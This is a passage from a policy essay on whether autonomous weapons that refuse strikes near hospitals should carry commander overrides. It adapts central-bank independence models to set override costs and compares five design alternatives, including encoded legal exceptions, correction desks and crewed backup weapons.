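
Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy. A government can raise output for a while by letting inflation run higher than people expect. But people learn to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in output. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker will also do too little when a shock causes a deep recession.

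Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model lets the government overrule this banker but attaches a penalty, such as lost votes or a damaged reputation. With no penalty, the government overrules the banker whenever it is tempted, and nobody believes the promise of low inflation. If the penalty is infinite, the banker's caution prevails even in a catastrophe. The best penalty is high enough to deter the government in ordinary times but low enough to be worth accepting in an extreme case. Because extreme cases are rare, allowing for them does little damage to the promise.

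Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, restates the mechanism in a simple form. Let *g* be the inflation rate that the government would choose, *π* the rate that the banker chooses, and *C* the cost of overruling. The government leaves the banker alone as long as

½(*π* − *g*)² ≤ *C*,

which means that the banker's rate must be within √(2*C*) of the government's. If the government wants 4 per cent inflation and *C* is 2, the banker can safely choose anything from 2 to 6 per cent. A banker who would prefer 1 per cent will choose 2, which is just enough to avoid being overruled. In this model the government therefore never uses its power, although having the power changes what the banker does. Geraats notes that it might use the power if the banker were unsure what the government wanted.

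Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, describe the resulting policy as one that responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones. They also give some evidence that rigidity can do harm. Among industrialised countries, those with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions. In the disinflations of the early 1980s, Germany lost nearly twice as much output as the United States for each percentage point by which inflation fell, despite the German central bank's reputation for firmness. But the evidence is mixed, because on average, countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth.

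The best setting also depends on circumstances. In *The Ultimate Determinants of Central Bank Independence*, Eijffinger and Schaling (1995) used Rogoff's measure, the extra weight the banker puts on inflation, rather than Lohmann's cost. They proved that the best weight is above zero but finite, as long as there is a normal level of unemployment that policymakers are tempted to push down. This weight rises with that level and falls as economic shocks vary more. By analogy, an override should be harder to use when the commander has stronger reasons to misuse it, and easier when the system is working in conditions its designers could not predict.

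The analogy fails in one important respect, because a weapon's software can't anticipate the commander's displeasure and give way a little, as the banker does with the government. The nearest equivalent is a designer who works out in advance which exceptions commanders will have good legal grounds to want, and writes them into the code. The better the designer does this, the less often commanders need the override. But designers can't foresee everything, so commanders would sometimes use it, unlike Lohmann's government.

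Geraats adds to the theory an argument for secrecy. If the government can't see all of the bank's economic information, it can't tell whether a surprising decision reflects the bank's preferences or a shock the government missed. This makes the government more reluctant to interfere, even when overruling the bank carries no penalty. A weapon that refused without giving a reason might have the same effect on a commander, who would wonder what the sensors had detected. But the commander would then be unable to see that the system had confused the quarry with the hospital. Secrecy would discourage justified overrides along with the others, so it is better to explain the refusal and make overrides difficult in some other way.

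### What an override should cost a commander

Lohmann's idea needs some adapting, because a commander's temptation differs from a government's. Suppose a strike is expected to save *b* lives and to kill *h* civilians, where *h* includes the chance that the commander has the facts wrong. Suppose also, as a simplification, that an override is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *h*. The commander is close to the people in the town and far from the people near the launcher, and so counts only a fraction *w* of the harm to civilians. If using the override also has a personal cost *c*, measured on the same scale, the commander will use it when

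*b* > *wh* + *c*.

This matches the right test, *b* > *h*, only if

*c* = (1 − *w*)*h*.

The cost that corrects the bias therefore rises with the number of civilians in danger. If the commander counts three quarters of the harm, a fixed cost worth one life has these effects:

| Civilians expected to die | Cost that would correct the bias | Lives saved at which an override is worthwhile | Lives saved at which the commander overrides |
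| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | More than 1 | More than 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | More than 4 | More than 4 |
| 12 | 3 | More than 12 | More than 10 |
| 40 | 10 | More than 40 | More than 31 |

A fixed cost hinders small strikes that would do little harm, and is too low when the most lives are at stake. It works better for the central bank, because in Geraats's version of the model the government's temptation to inflate is the same for every shock, whereas the commander's bias grows with *h*.

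Fear makes the problem worse, because a commander under rocket fire may overestimate the lives a strike will save as well as undercount the harm. If the commander overestimates *b* by half, the cost at which the two tests agree rises from 0.25*h* to 0.75*h*.

A force could require more senior approval for more dangerous overrides. A second officer on the spot might be enough for a strike on an empty quarry, while any strike likely to kill several civilians would need the consent of a general and a lawyer. But the person who wants to fire has a reason to estimate *h* low, and even a method used in good faith can be badly wrong, as Israel's phone-use model was. Somebody outside the unit should therefore make the estimate, and should use the upper end of the range when the evidence is poor.

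Approval also takes time, and the delay harms the people in the town. A personal penalty would avoid the delay, but it is too unlikely to replace the approvals. In the rough calculation, an unjustified override has a 1-in-42 chance of leading to a penalty, so a commander would have to dread the penalty as much as 126 deaths for the risk of it to matter as much to them as three deaths.

This analysis applies only to mistaken refusals and policy margins (limits that a force has set more strictly than the law requires), where the strike may be lawful. It doesn't apply to the full ward, where the attack is forbidden. No value of *b* makes that attack lawful, and a commander who accepts the burden and attacks still commits a violation. Even for a lawful strike, the formula is only a guide to how difficult the override should be to invoke. The commander must still apply the proportionality rule,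 which involves more than counting lives.

### How an available override changes behaviour

So far the number of emergencies has been fixed. In practice people will behave differently once they know that an override exists.

An enemy can create the emergency that permits an override. If the trigger is rockets landing on the town, it could fire a few from beside a hospital ward, hoping that the reply kills patients and gives it propaganda. It could also fake a threat, for example with a false report that the next rocket carries a chemical warhead. But an enemy who knows that no override exists can keep its launchers next to hospitals in some safety. Encoding the law's own exception, which doesn't depend on urgency, reduces that safety without creating an emergency trigger.

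Superiors can also press a commander to use an override. Some shops keep their cash in a time-locked safe and post a notice that the staff can't open it, so that a robber gains nothing by threatening them. Having no override protects a commander in the same way from a colonel who wants the launcher destroyed whatever it takes. If there is an override, the colonel can ask why the commander didn't use it. The pressure will mostly be toward overriding, because everyone will know about the people whom the next rocket kills, while aerial video may never show the patients killed because of an override. Requiring a second officer's code helps only if that officer doesn't answer to the same colonel.

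An override may make designers careless. A programmer with a deadline can leave out the exception for a hospital that has ignored a warning, reasoning that the commander can always override the refusal. Many such decisions would move the system towards the case in which 3,000 refusals are mistaken and the override looks indispensable. A force could resist this by treating every justified override as a defect and charging the contractor a penalty if it isn't fixed by a deadline.

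Planners may also come to rely on the override. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, an economics paper about currencies tied to one another at fixed rates, describes a related danger. According to the paper, a rule with an escape clause can in principle be better than a rigid rule, but a government that can devalue, and would suffer politically for it, may end up far worse off than one that has fixed its exchange rate for good. Traders who expect a devaluation demand higher interest rates, which make holding the rate more painful and devaluation more likely. Similarly, a brigade that expects to use the override might leave its artillery behind, and its commander would then really have no alternative when the weapon's limits prevent it from firing.

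There is also a reasonable argument that an override makes limits stricter. Governments are more willing to sign trade agreements that let them temporarily protect an industry in a crisis. Similarly, a general who fears that a weapon will mistakenly block a strike may accept a hard block on attacking hospitals only if it can be overridden. Without an override, the general might demand looser limits or use an older weapon that has none. This argument is probably strongest when a weapon is new and nobody knows how often it will be wrong.

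### Five alternatives for the hospital launcher

A force has options besides a general override or nothing. The table applies five alternatives to the launcher. The law permits the strike in the first three situations, subject to the usual tests, but not in the last.

| Alternative | In the quarry, misplaced by a sensor error | In the hospital car park, after an ignored warning | In a yard 300 metres away, inside a 500-metre policy margin | Against the wall of the full ward |
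| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No override | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lawful exceptions in the code | Refuses | Can fire | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fast correction of errors | Can fire once staff correct the position | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Override for policy margins only | Refuses | Refuses | Can fire | Refuses |
| Another weapon under human control | Crew can fire | Crew can fire | Crew can fire if the force waives its rule | Only people can prevent the attack |

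A system without an override would prevent all 990 unjustified strikes in the first calculation, and would also protect the commander from the colonel. Arkin and colleagues suggested that leaving the override out might be wise. They also pointed out that a robot, unlike a soldier, never has to fire to save itself, so it can wait when a frightened person would shoot.

The law supports this option in one respect. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, emphasise that IHL permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. A weapon that wrongly refuses a lawful strike therefore doesn't breach the rules on attack. They argue more broadly that people in war should keep the freedom to spare someone whom the law lets them kill. They recall George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his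 trousers. Protecting this freedom not to fire calls for a stop override but doesn't require a permissive one.

The best argument against this option is the danger to the people in the town. If the launcher is in the quarry, they may die because of a map error that an observer on the hillside could have corrected in seconds. Mistaken refusals did harm in the Strom trial and probably at Ganjgal.

Lawyers and engineers can write the exception for a misused hospital into the software before a war, without the pressure of combat. The software would prompt every commander for the same information: who saw the harmful act, who gave the warning, when the deadline passed and which part of the hospital the enemy was using. Lawyers could also test the rule against past cases. With the exception in the code, the car park case would not need an override.

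Some of the conditions can't be reduced to a form, however. Whether a deadline was reasonable depends on how many patients the staff had to move. A commander in a hurry can also tick "warning given" when nobody gave one. The system will then treat an unlawful strike as an ordinary one, and may skip the second code and the outside notice that an override would trigger. That entry should therefore require evidence, such as a recording of the radio message.

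A more accurate code could also lead to more killing if the weapon fires whenever the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would always use the full force the law allows against every legitimate target. To prevent this, the exception should unlock the weapon but leave a person to decide whether to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build weapons that hold back as people sometimes do, but they see few signs that states plan to build them.

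A staffed desk with its own imagery and maps could quickly look at the quarry, confirm the error and correct the position. The person at the desk wouldn't be under fire and would have no particular stake in the strike. This should stop many unjustified overrides while letting most justified ones through. It would also spare the next commander the same refusal, because a correction, unlike an override, changes the system's map.

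The desk is most likely to fail when commanders most need it. The enemy may jam the link, or a mass attack may produce requests faster than the staff can handle them. If each correction takes five minutes, a desk of three people can handle 36 in an hour, and the fortieth commander will still be waiting under rocket fire. The staff may also be wrong or too cautious, as they were at Ganjgal. If they come under pressure to approve requests, someone can relabel a real hospital as an empty building. A correction should therefore require positive evidence of an error, and the force should record who made it and check a sample afterwards.

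An override could apply only to policy margins, the limits that the force set itself, while the software kept every limit taken from the law locked. For example, the force may let a commander lift its own 500-metre rule for the launcher in the yard. This is technically possible because the rule records in Arkin's governor already include the source of each rule. Commanders would gain some flexibility in an emergency, and the software would still block the weapon from firing at the ward.

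The objection is that a margin often exists because maps, sensors and weapons are inaccurate. With a position error as large as the one in the quarry case, a launcher that appears to be 300 metres from the hospital could be inside its grounds. A commander who lifts the margin may hit the hospital while every legal limit in the software is still on. The override should therefore be available only when the position is reliable, which two independent navigation sources could help to establish. This kind of override also depends on the government honestly labelling each rule as law or policy. A government that wanted more freedom could relabel a legal rule as policy, and few people outside the force would notice.

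These last three alternatives could be combined. In theory, a weapon with encoded exceptions, a correction desk and an override for margins could carry out every lawful strike in the table and still block an attack on the ward. In practice, somebody could supply a false fact to any of the three, so people would argue about the evidence instead of whether there was an emergency. That would still be an improvement, because a reviewer can at least check the evidence.

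The automated weapon could keep its limits without exception, and a commander who believed it had wrongly refused to attack a target would ask a gun crew or a pilot to do it. Several people would have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, as pilots did in Syria. The weapon would need no override command that an enemy might forge or a software fault might trigger. This also fits Gross's model, since a commander who broke the law would have to do so openly.

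But the second weapon may have no encoded limits, log or warning screen. A force that blocks its drones and then shells the same hospital with howitzers has gained very little. Older guns may also be less accurate, so the patients in the car park case could be in more danger from the crew than from a drone strike. And the crew may accept whatever target the targeting software gives them. Research on this is mixed. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, one study of the general public found that people trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but less-trained AI more than less-trained humans.

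The most serious danger is that a force will have no other weapon to use when the limits block a shot. A force that comes to depend on automated weapons will probably disband gun crews, close training courses and let its stocks of shells run down, because these look wasteful in peacetime. It would then have no other way to protect the people in the town. If this happened often, the government might order engineers to remove the limits from every weapon at once, in the middle of a war and with little testing, which would be far worse than a logged override for a single shot.

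A force that wants to do without an override therefore has to prepare alternatives before it needs them. It could keep some crewed weapons within range of the places it expects to defend, and hold exercises in which the automated system blocks firing and the unit has to manage without it. If units regularly fail those exercises, the force doesn't have another reliable means of firing and shouldn't plan as if it does.
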